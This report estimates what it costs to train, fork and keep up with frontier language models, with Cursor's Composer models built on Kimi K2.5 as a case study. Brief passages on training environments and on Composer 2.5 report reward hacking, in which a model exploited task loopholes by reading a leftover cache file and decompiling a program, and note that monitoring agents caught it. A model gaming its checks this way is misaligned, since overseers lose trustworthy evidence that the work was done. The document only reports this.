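A good method can be very cheap to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute went into developing methods used in open models such as Llama 3. One of them is FlashAttention, a faster way to run the calculations that relate the words in a text to each other. Developing it took about 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 700 chip-hours, or $1,400, by the formula above.

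Research costs more than that figure, which covers only an idea that worked. A company also has to pay for the ideas that fail, and it needs people who can spot them early.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how staff and chips combine:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the staff alone raises the rate of progress by 46%, while doubling both staff and compute doubles the rate. In the table above, OpenAI's 2024 research compute budget is 23 times Z.ai's. If the two companies had equally good research teams of the same size, OpenAI would make progress about four times as fast. This estimate ignores whatever Z.ai could learn from OpenAI, and it uses only one plausible choice of exponents.

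Salaries come on top of these compute costs. For example, 150 engineers and researchers at $400,000 each would add $60 million a year, about as much as the whole compute programme for a model like V3.2. The best researchers cost far more, and Epoch AI describes the enormous pay packages Meta offered some of them in 2025.

The builder also needs trillions of tokens of pretraining data, which staff have to collect, filter and mix in the right proportions. Most open-weight developers don't publish how they did this, so a newcomer who downloads their models still has to do the work.

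Reinforcement learning also needs training environments. An environment is software that gives the model a task, lets it act and scores the result, for example by running tests on a program the model wrote. Anthropic has thousands of them, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on Kaplan's December essay. Engineers have to check each one carefully, because a model can learn to exploit a mistake in the scoring instead of doing the task.

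Kaplan's data suggest that the work done after pretraining is worth paying for. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 but scored 12 points lower. A builder that spends its whole budget on pretraining will therefore have a mediocre assistant, even though its base model was expensive.

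### Frontier runs are smaller than outsiders thought

The estimate for GPT-5 dates from 2025, and frontier developers have mostly kept their training compute secret since then. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $225 million under the assumptions used for GPT-5. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

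Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish added that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so others might need larger runs for the same result.

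The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan's statement therefore doesn't establish that a copy of the best Claude model would cost under $225 million.

OpenAI's runs may be much larger. Our World in Data reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest compute estimate in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The formula gives a cost of $2.1 billion for this, but the real cost was probably lower because newer chips do more work per dollar than the H800. McCandlish's remark is another reason to treat any outside estimate of a closed model with caution.

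Open models have cost much less to train. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and cost $13 million. Its successor, Kimi K3, has almost three times as many weights and probably cost more. How much more depends on the amount of training data and how many weights the model uses at once.

Anthropic's overall spending gives a better idea of what it costs to compete at the frontier. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A $225 million training run is about 2% of that quarter's bill. Much of the rest pays for serving customers rather than research. But Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic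 data and reinforcement learning. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

### Public and non-profit models

Universities, foundations and governments have also trained models from scratch. Mozilla mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre published that model, Apertus, in September 2025. In the United States, the non-profit Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025. South Korea's government is funding several teams to build national models, and one of them, led by LG, built K-EXAONE.

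The table estimates their training compute with a common rule of thumb of six operations for each weight the model uses on each token of training text. The last column lists an older model with roughly similar results in the developers' own comparisons.

| Model | Resources behind the programme | Training compute (FLOP) | Run cost by the formula | Similar older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Over 20 million chip-hours a year | 6.3 × 10^24 | $14 million | Llama 3.1 70B, July 2024 |
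| Olmo 3 32B | $152 million over five years | 1.1 × 10^24 | $2.5 million | Qwen3 32B, April 2025 |
| K-EXAONE | Part of a budget of about $380 million | 1.5 × 10^24 | $3.4 million | Qwen3 235B, July 2025 |

Olmo 3 provides a check on the formula. Ai2 used 1,024 chips for about 56 days and put the cost at $2.75 million, also at $2 per chip-hour. The formula gives $2.5 million.

Apertus took about 50% more compute than DeepSeek-V3.2 but came out at the level of a model more than a year old. One reason is that Apertus uses all 70 billion of its weights for every token, while V3.2 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion, so DeepSeek could train a much larger model with less computation. The Swiss team also left out websites that had opted out of AI training, covered more than a thousand languages, and skipped the long reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model. Some of these choices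 deliberately favoured openness and legal safety. Because of these differences in design and training, more chips alone wouldn't have brought Apertus level with V3.2.

K-EXAONE came closer to the frontier. If it really matched Qwen3 235B when it appeared around the start of 2026, it was eight to nine months behind closed models, because OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April 2025. The South Korean programme aims for 95% of the performance of the world's leading models and drops teams at regular evaluations.

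In January 2026, the government dropped the team led by Naver Cloud, one of the country's largest technology companies, from that programme, partly because its model contained a component from Alibaba's Qwen. A builder that wants to depend on nobody has to pay to make components it could otherwise reuse.

### Who can afford one model, and who can afford the next

A programme for one model like V3.2 costs perhaps $40 million to $150 million in compute, and salaries could add $60 million a year. A national government, a large company or a well-funded start-up can pay that. A university consortium can do it if it has a public supercomputer, though the results so far have been weaker. Hospitals and most other adopters can't afford it.

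Building one competitive model doesn't keep its developer up to date. An organisation that takes a year to match today's best open model will have spent tens of millions of dollars on a model worse than the best one it could by then download for free. Building a model can still make sense for a government that fears losing access to foreign models, or that needs a model for a language other developers neglect.

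A developer can release a better model every few months without doing a new pretraining run each time. Z.ai released GLM-4.7 83 days after GLM-4.6, and Epoch AI estimates that both used the same training compute, 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. GLM-4.7 scored about three points higher on the ECI. The compute estimates may miss some post-training, but Z.ai clearly didn't start again from scratch.

Keeping a regular place among the open developers required a permanent research operation, and the $216 million that Z.ai spent on research compute in a year is a reasonable guide to what that cost in 2025. A builder that did a new training run of V3.2's size every quarter would pay about $38 million a year for the runs. If the runs made up the same share of the programme's cost as at Z.ai, the whole programme would cost about $310 million a year.

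The price of a training run is likely to rise. Our World in Data finds that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, while Epoch AI says AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If both trends held for open models, a $9.4 million run would become a $31 million run after one year and a $103 million run after two. Better algorithms could let a builder use less compute, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests, but the builder would have to discover them or wait for somebody to publish them.

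Frontier companies can keep spending because customers pay for much of it. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It had also made compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, which only a company expecting enormous sales could justify.

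Building a new competitive model every few months is therefore realistic for companies that sell AI to many customers, and for large companies such as Amazon and Alibaba that can subsidise it from other businesses. A government could afford to keep pace with the open developers if it renewed a budget of several hundred million dollars every year. An adopter that wants a model only for its own staff has no sales to spread the cost over, so it has a strong reason to start from weights that someone else has paid to train.

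## What further training of a downloaded model can achieve

An adopter of a downloaded model can improve it in several ways. The methods that need the least computing power leave the weights unchanged, while those that need the most can take more than the original developer used. Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI agents, has used nearly all of these methods. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model it trained from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5.

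### Better tools and more computation per answer

An AI agent works inside a harness, the software that shows files to the model, runs its commands and returns the results. The same weights can score quite differently in different harnesses. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives Kimi K2.5 a score of 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing faults in real software projects. Moonshot, the model's developer, had reported 73.0% with its own harness. The developer's harness doesn't always produce the higher score. Z.ai reported 56.2% for its GLM-5 on Terminal-Bench, but the model scored 59.6% in Cursor's harness.

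An adopter can also let the model work longer on each answer. CursorBench, Cursor's in-house test, uses tasks from its engineers' real coding sessions. In version 3.2 of the test, from July 2026, Cursor ran Kimi K3 at three levels of effort:

| Effort | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.5% | 13,007 | $0.99 |
| High | 59.7% | 26,846 | $1.89 |
| Max | 60.8% | 38,428 | $2.70 |

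The first doubling of tokens added nine points. The next step cost 43% more and added one point, which may be within the noise.

Repeated attempts also help if the adopter can tell which attempt worked. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 40%, four attempts give an 87% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks. Many kinds of work also have no automatic check to pick out the right answer.

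None of this can damage the model, because the weights stay the same, but every task takes the adopter more time and money. Customers of closed models can also turn up the effort. On the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 37.6% at low effort and 61.1% at maximum effort. Extra computation therefore improves a snapshot's results without necessarily bringing it closer to the frontier.

### Light fine-tuning

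The next cheapest option is to train the model briefly on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of the work it should do. A hospital might use old discharge letters paired with the notes doctors used to write them.

Engineers often do this without altering the original weights, by training a small add-on. In low-rank adaptation, the most common version, they take a table of weights *W* and add the product of two much thinner tables:

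*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is 8,000 by 8,000, it contains 64 million numbers. If *B* is 8,000 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 8,000, the engineers train only 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. They can also remove the add-on to get the original model back.

Light fine-tuning works well for teaching a model a format, a house style or a narrow classification task, but not for teaching it a large body of new knowledge, because a few thousand examples contain only a little of that knowledge.

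Further training can also make the model worse at other things, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the same weights serve many purposes. If the hospital trains only on discharge letters, the weights are adjusted to improve the letters, and nothing in the training data penalises changes that make the model's French worse. The model may also become less likely to refuse dangerous requests, since the letters contain no examples of refusing.

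The usual way to protect a model's existing abilities during further training is to mix some of the original kinds of training data into the new material. Most open-weight developers don't publish that data, so an adopter has to approximate it. The adopter also needs to test abilities it didn't set out to change, or it won't notice which ones the model has lost.

### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of training, this time on a large body of text from one field or language. This can add knowledge that light fine-tuning can't, but it also changes the weights much more, which raises the risk of forgetting.

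To choose a base model, Cursor compared three open models on its own tests. Kimi K2.5 scored highest on factual questions about programming, with 83.2%, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek V3.2 did better on the other two tests, which measured keeping track of a file through many edits and predicting Cursor's private code. Cursor chose K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor ignored the models' scores as coding agents because it had found that reinforcement learning can change those skills drastically.

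Cursor then trained K2.5 on a large collection of text, mostly code. It used most of the computing power on passages of about 32,000 tokens and less on passages of up to 256,000, so that the model could handle long files and sessions. After that, it briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks.

A model that predicts code better isn't necessarily a better agent, so Cursor tested the connection on a smaller model, a 30-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards afterwards. Three copies of one small model are limited evidence, but the result supports doing continued pretraining before reinforcement learning.

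The published results for Composer 2 cover only coding, so they don't show how much of K2.5's ability in medicine, law or foreign languages remains. Cursor's customers may not care, but an adopter that wanted one model for several departments would.

### Large-scale reinforcement learning

In Cursor's reinforcement learning, the model attempts a coding task several times, software scores each attempt, and an algorithm makes the better attempts more likely. An attempt's influence on training depends on its advantage, which is its score minus the average score of the attempts at that task.

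Suppose the model attempts a task eight times, and two attempts pass (reward 1) while six fail (reward 0). The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Cursor therefore has to keep finding harder tasks as the model improves.

Some versions of this method also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor left that step out because it can magnify trivial differences. If all eight attempts are correct but one gets 0.99 instead of 1 for slightly clumsy style, that attempt's advantage is about −0.009. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns this into −2.65, whereas a failed attempt in the earlier group would get only −0.58, so the model would learn more from the style flaw than from the failure.

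Cursor ran the tasks in copies of its product, with the same tools that customers' agents use. Each attempt needed a separate simulated computer, and each cluster of machines could run hundreds of thousands of these simulated computers. Cursor also penalised long answers, but the penalty grew more slowly as a task got longer, so the model learned to handle easy requests quickly and spend more time on hard ones.

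Cursor found that the model's success rate on a single attempt and its best result from many attempts both rose throughout the run. The model seems to have learned to solve some tasks that had been out of reach, although Cursor tested this only on coding. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at what it could already do occasionally, but in that case the best result from many attempts should have stayed flat.

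The method also produces side effects. During training, Composer 2 started writing long trains of thought in its code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the command line. Cursor noticed these behaviors and added rewards to correct them. An adopter that doesn't monitor training closely could end up with a model that scores well but is unpleasant to use.

### Composer 2 against its base and closed models

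Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, but confirmed the connection after users spotted it. Willison (2026) reproduces Moonshot's response of 20 March, which offered congratulations and said Cursor was using K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership. The response came less than two months after K2.5's release.

The table gives percentages from Cursor's tests, with each model developer's own reported score in brackets. The main Terminal-Bench figures for Anthropic's models come from the benchmark's official leaderboard.

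| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.4 | 73.8 (76.2) | 52.1 (59.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5 | 68.3 | 60.5 (62.2) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 74.8 | 64.8 (77.3) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

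Composer 2's gain over its base, K2.5, varies greatly by test. It was 25 points on CursorBench and 11 to 14 on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it was almost nine points in Cursor's harness but less than one point if we use Moonshot's figure for K2.5. Composer 2 therefore probably learned, in part, how to work well with Cursor's tools.

Composer 2's lag also varies by benchmark. Among the closed models in the table, only GPT-5.4 did better on CursorBench, and it was about two weeks old when Composer 2 came out. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.5 had reached the same level as Composer 2 almost four months earlier. K2.5 itself had been 5.7 months behind on Epoch AI's general index.

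CursorBench favours Composer 2 in some ways. Cursor's own staff supplied the tasks, the model had trained in the same harness, and Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the company used the benchmark throughout training. But the tasks are closer to what customers want. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the answers aren't on the internet for other models to memorise. A strong result on CursorBench is good evidence that the model suits Cursor's customers, but much weaker evidence of its programming ability in general.

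About a quarter of the computing power behind these results went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to a company vice-president quoted in eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that training the base model, K2.5, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and cost $13 million. If that was a quarter of the total, Cursor added about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $39 million at the same price per operation. The true cost could be lower, because Cursor used newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic, or higher, because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently.

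### Composer 2.5, from the same base

Later that spring Cursor released Composer 2.5, which started from the same K2.5 weights. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, training used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests then check the result automatically.

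Cursor also found a way to correct individual mistakes. An agent may call a tool that doesn't exist, recover, and still finish the job hundreds of steps later, so the mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserted a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake and recorded how it changed the model's probabilities for its next words. It then trained the model to produce those probabilities without the hint.

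The new tasks had loopholes. In one case, Cursor had deleted a function and the model recovered part of it from a leftover cache file. In another, the model decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing code. Cursor caught these tricks with monitoring agents, which an adopter training at this scale also has to build.

Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of the final model's computing power to Cursor's own training. By the same rough method as before, that is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or $74 million. The page also compares the result with two closed models:

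| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| CursorBench 3.1 | 52.2 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 64.3 |

The CursorBench scores for the closed models are from their highest effort settings. At default settings, both scored lower than Composer 2.5. Composer 2's score is lower than in the earlier table because Cursor had made the test harder.

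An independent evaluation found largely similar results. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the newsletter The Batch, gives results from Artificial Analysis, which tests each model together with a harness. Composer 2.5 in Cursor's harness scored 63, behind GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's harness with 65 and Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's with 67. Composer 2.5 beat both closed models when they ran in Cursor's harness. It cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus.

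### Whether an old base has a ceiling

When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total computing power. This could be a sign that K2.5 had reached its limit. K2.5 is probably smaller than closed models of similar ability, as the *Composer 2 Technical Report* acknowledges, and a fixed number of weights can store only a limited amount of information.

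The scores don't show such a limit, however. Composer 2.5 has the same base as Composer 2 but scored 11 points higher on CursorBench 3.1 and more than seven points higher on Terminal-Bench. Cursor also promised in *Introducing Grok 4.5* to keep releasing models of Composer 2.5's size.

A shortage of chips explains the timing at least as well. When Cursor announced its partnership with SpaceX, it said a lack of computing power had been holding back its training. Once it had access to far more, starting from a downloaded model saved it relatively little. K2.5 accounted for 15% of the computing power used to train Composer 2.5, and would account for only about 1.5% if a model took ten times as much computing power to train.

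Cursor also had commercial reasons to have its own model. IDC (2026), a market research firm, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI supplied many of the models in Cursor's product while selling rival coding tools. Its own model gave Cursor more control over prices and release dates. Cursor now also wanted to sell more than a coding model. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that the new model would work beyond coding and match the size of the leading closed models.

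In July 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. Grok 4.5 fits the description of the promised model, though Cursor doesn't say they are the same. Its high score on CursorBench is unreliable because the training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code.

Training from scratch didn't put Cursor at the frontier either. Its newest model, Grok 4.7, scores 48.6% on the current version of CursorBench, according to Cursor. Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads with 65.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 61.3%. The age of Kimi K2.5 therefore can't be the only thing limiting Cursor's models.

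A more immediate problem with the old base was that Moonshot kept improving its own models. The table combines two versions of CursorBench, and we can't compare scores across versions.

| Model | CursorBench 3.1 | CursorBench 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9 | |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47.6 | |
| Composer 2 | 52.2 | |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.7 | 49.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| Kimi K3 | | 60.8 |

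By early July, anyone could download a Kimi model that matched Composer 2 on Cursor's own test. Within a few months of Composer 2.5's release, Kimi K3 had overtaken it. Cursor's training had put it one or two releases ahead of the open models. Composer 2.5 remained much cheaper, at $0.44 per task, while K3 cost $1.89 or $2.70 at the two effort levels where it scored higher.

### Moving a fork to a newer base

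A newer base model contains none of the improvements made to a fork of an older one. To carry them over, the owner has to repeat the continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from the new weights, then rerun every test.

The owner can reuse its data, training tasks and benchmarks, which may have taken more work than the training run. The owner may need to redo some of the engineering. For example, Cursor adapted its training software to K2.5's internal design, and a base model with a different design would need different adjustments.

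Cursor used Kimi K2.5 again for Composer 2.5, even though K2.6 had come out in April and scored almost 16 points higher on CursorBench. Cursor had already found that a base model's skill as an agent is a poor predictor of how good it will be after reinforcement learning. If most of K2.6's advantage came from Moonshot's own post-training, Cursor's training might have replaced it anyway. An adopter that does only light fine-tuning, however, keeps most of the new base's advantage.

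A possible shortcut is to transfer the weight difference. The adopter subtracts the old base from the old fork, number by number, and adds the result to the new base:

new fork = new base + (old fork − old base)

If training moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.58, and the same weight is 0.53 in the new base, its value in the new fork is 0.53 + 0.08 = 0.61. The calculation needs no training and takes very little time even for a large model.

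The shortcut requires both bases to have the same layout, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. It therefore can't transfer Composer 2.5's changes from K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Even with the same layout, two networks trained separately can store the same skill in different places, and adding 0.08 to a weight that has a different function in the new base is as likely to harm the model as to help it. The shortcut makes most sense when the developer made the new base by training the old one a little further.

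Even between closely related models, the old changes were fitted to surrounding weights that differ in the new model. An adopter who carries the changes over should treat the resulting model as a starting point for a shorter round of training and test it as thoroughly as any new model. A national project that moved from a Mistral model to a Qwen one couldn't use the shortcut at all and would have to repeat its continued pretraining on the national language.

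Cursor and SpaceXAI have instead used data to carry improvements from one model to the next. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, they had Grok 4.5 rewrite the worked examples used in fine-tuning, and filtered out the bad ones. Because the examples are text, they work with a base of any size or design. The next model, Grok 4.7, had a new and larger base. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that it scored 37.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 20.3% for Grok 4.6, and 56.7% on a test of clinical reasoning, up from 48.5%. The developers also lengthened the reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the base.

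### Where a fork can match the frontier

Composer 2.5 came close to the best closed models at programming, which suits this kind of training unusually well because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. Cursor could therefore score huge numbers of attempts without paying people to read them. A computer can't check discharge letters this way, so a hospital would need doctors to score them, or a second model whose scoring the doctors had tested.

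Cursor also trains its model on feedback from customers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes giving users new versions of the model and turning their reactions into rewards. In a comparison on Composer 1.5, reported by Daily Dose of Data Science, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. These gains are small, but Cursor can repeat the process several times a day, and no competitor can download the data.

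Specialising helps a smaller model perform better in its chosen field. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* summarises a Cursor researcher's argument that a model's weights have finite capacity, all of which Cursor can devote to software engineering. The same argument counts against using a fork to match the frontier in every field at once. Each field would need its own data, tasks and tests, and training for one could erase what the model had learned in another. When Cursor wanted a model for finance, law and science as well as code, it used a much broader mixture of data and trained jointly with a company that had far more chips.

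An adopter with less money can realistically aim for a narrow task that it can score reliably and that closed developers have little reason to train for. Light fine-tuning and a good harness may be enough for such a task, and both are cheap to redo on the next base model. Cursor's approach makes sense for a company with tens of millions of dollars to spend on training and enough customers to recover the cost before the next open release catches up.

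## How followers catch up with less compute

Many adopters rely on open models from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. The best open models are only months behind the leading closed ones, even though their developers have much less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI's advantage was even larger.

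The compute used for single training runs can differ by a similar factor. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and its speculative guess for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10^25. Yet R1 was only about four months behind the preview version of o1.

Epoch AI considers three ways for a follower to make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. If both sides halve the compute they need, the leader still has ten times as much as the follower.

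### Getting the same ability from less compute

Algorithmic efficiency describes how much compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked it for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that by 2019, developers could match AlexNet, a 2012 model, with 44 times less compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a similar estimate for language models. They put models on a single capability scale and fitted a simple formula:

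capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much ability extra compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To estimate *k*, the researchers compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation used the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. The average *k* was 0.168, so ten times the compute raises ability by 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 points. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.30 points a year.

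A follower with a tenth of a leader's compute therefore needs about 1.3 years of better methods to reach the leader's present level (0.39 ÷ 0.30). We can also express the yearly rise in *b* as a sixfold fall in the compute needed for a given ability, which leads to the same answer:

months = 12 × ln(compute deficit) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain) = 12 × ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 15

The leader keeps improving during those 15 months, so the follower is still behind at the end. If the compute gap stays tenfold, the lag stays at 15 months.

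The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimating *k* from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain and a 20-month lag, while Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain and a nine-month lag. Ho and colleagues report a full range of one to fifty, and with a gain of one the follower would never catch up.

The calculation also assumes that followers adopt each new method as soon as the leaders do. If they adopt everything three months late, the lag is 18 months.

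It also assumes that neither side increases its training compute. If both sides double theirs every year, the gap stays tenfold, but the lag falls to about 11 months because the follower is trying to match models that the leader built earlier, with less compute.

### Better methods help the leaders too

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to introduce two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. The access effect is that people with $5 can now train a model that used to cost $1,000. The performance effect is that people with $1,000 can now train a much better one.

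Together, these effects let more and more developers reach each ability, while the biggest spenders still reach new ones first. Pilz and colleagues expected leaders to extend their advantage by spending more and keeping their methods secret. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

The leaders' advantage matters less on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further progress made little practical difference and smaller developers could catch up. The same may be true of writing a hospital's discharge letters.

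### Advances that pay off only at large scale

Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one, because they didn't have enough data to test this. If large runs benefit more, the leaders gain more from the same discovery than followers do.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect by training small language models of two designs: the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and the transformer, which almost all current language models use. The LSTMs needed about eight times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continues up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the researchers use as the compute level for 2023, LSTMs would need about 350 times as much.

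Most of the other improvements they tested saved a modest share of compute, about the same at every size. In their reconstruction of progress between 2012 and 2023, 88% of the efficiency gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes that helped more in larger runs. These were the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. They conclude that developers with more compute benefited more from new algorithms.

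Suppose a leader has ten times as much effective compute as a follower, and a new method cuts the follower's compute needs by half and the leader's by two thirds. The leader's advantage then grows from tenfold to fifteenfold. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, the follower's lag increases from 15 months to 18.

This objection is weaker for today's open developers than it seems. R1's training run was about 300 times larger than the 2023 level in the study, so DeepSeek already gets the large-scale benefit of transformers. The leaders gain an extra advantage only if newer methods also work better at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP than at 10^24. The experiments can't show whether they do, since the largest model had 29 million weights and the study covers no methods invented after 2023.

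Researchers also disagree about how much of past progress fits this pattern. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) attributed about 20% of the gains over nine years to the transformer, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of their reconstructed gains to it. Their findings still suggest that a follower with few chips could discard a method that helps only in large runs, because it may look unimpressive in small tests.

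### Inventing better methods

Followers who are short of chips have a strong reason to look for ways to use less compute. They may also be freer to risk trying an unusual design, because they lose less if a training run fails. DeepSeek's inventions include MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt at a task with other attempts at the same task.

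Followers could keep up this way only if they found savings faster than the leaders do. Epoch AI doubts they can, because testing ideas also takes compute. The leaders also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for living costs, the American salaries are about twice as high.

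Past inventions aren't evidence of an advantage for followers either. Google and OpenAI produced transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with compute, and the first reasoning models.

Followers that publish their methods also lose some of the advantage. A leader that adopts one of DeepSeek's techniques gets the same saving and still has ten times the compute, so a new technique helps a follower catch up only until the leaders adopt it.

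### Copying the leaders' methods

Building something is easier once you know that it works. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, knowing only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI's rough estimate is that it needed half the compute.

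Companies copied reasoning models in much the same way. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers brought out reasoning models within months.

Copying still takes time, because even a follower that understood a new method on the day a closed model came out would need to train its own model with it. If that took three months, the leaders would make three more months of progress. The follower usually has to work out missing details too, and both Z.ai and MiniMax still spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs.

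Leaders can also copy others, perhaps faster than followers can. Epoch AI heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. Leaders can also read the papers and use the weights that open developers publish, and researchers move in both directions between leading companies and followers.

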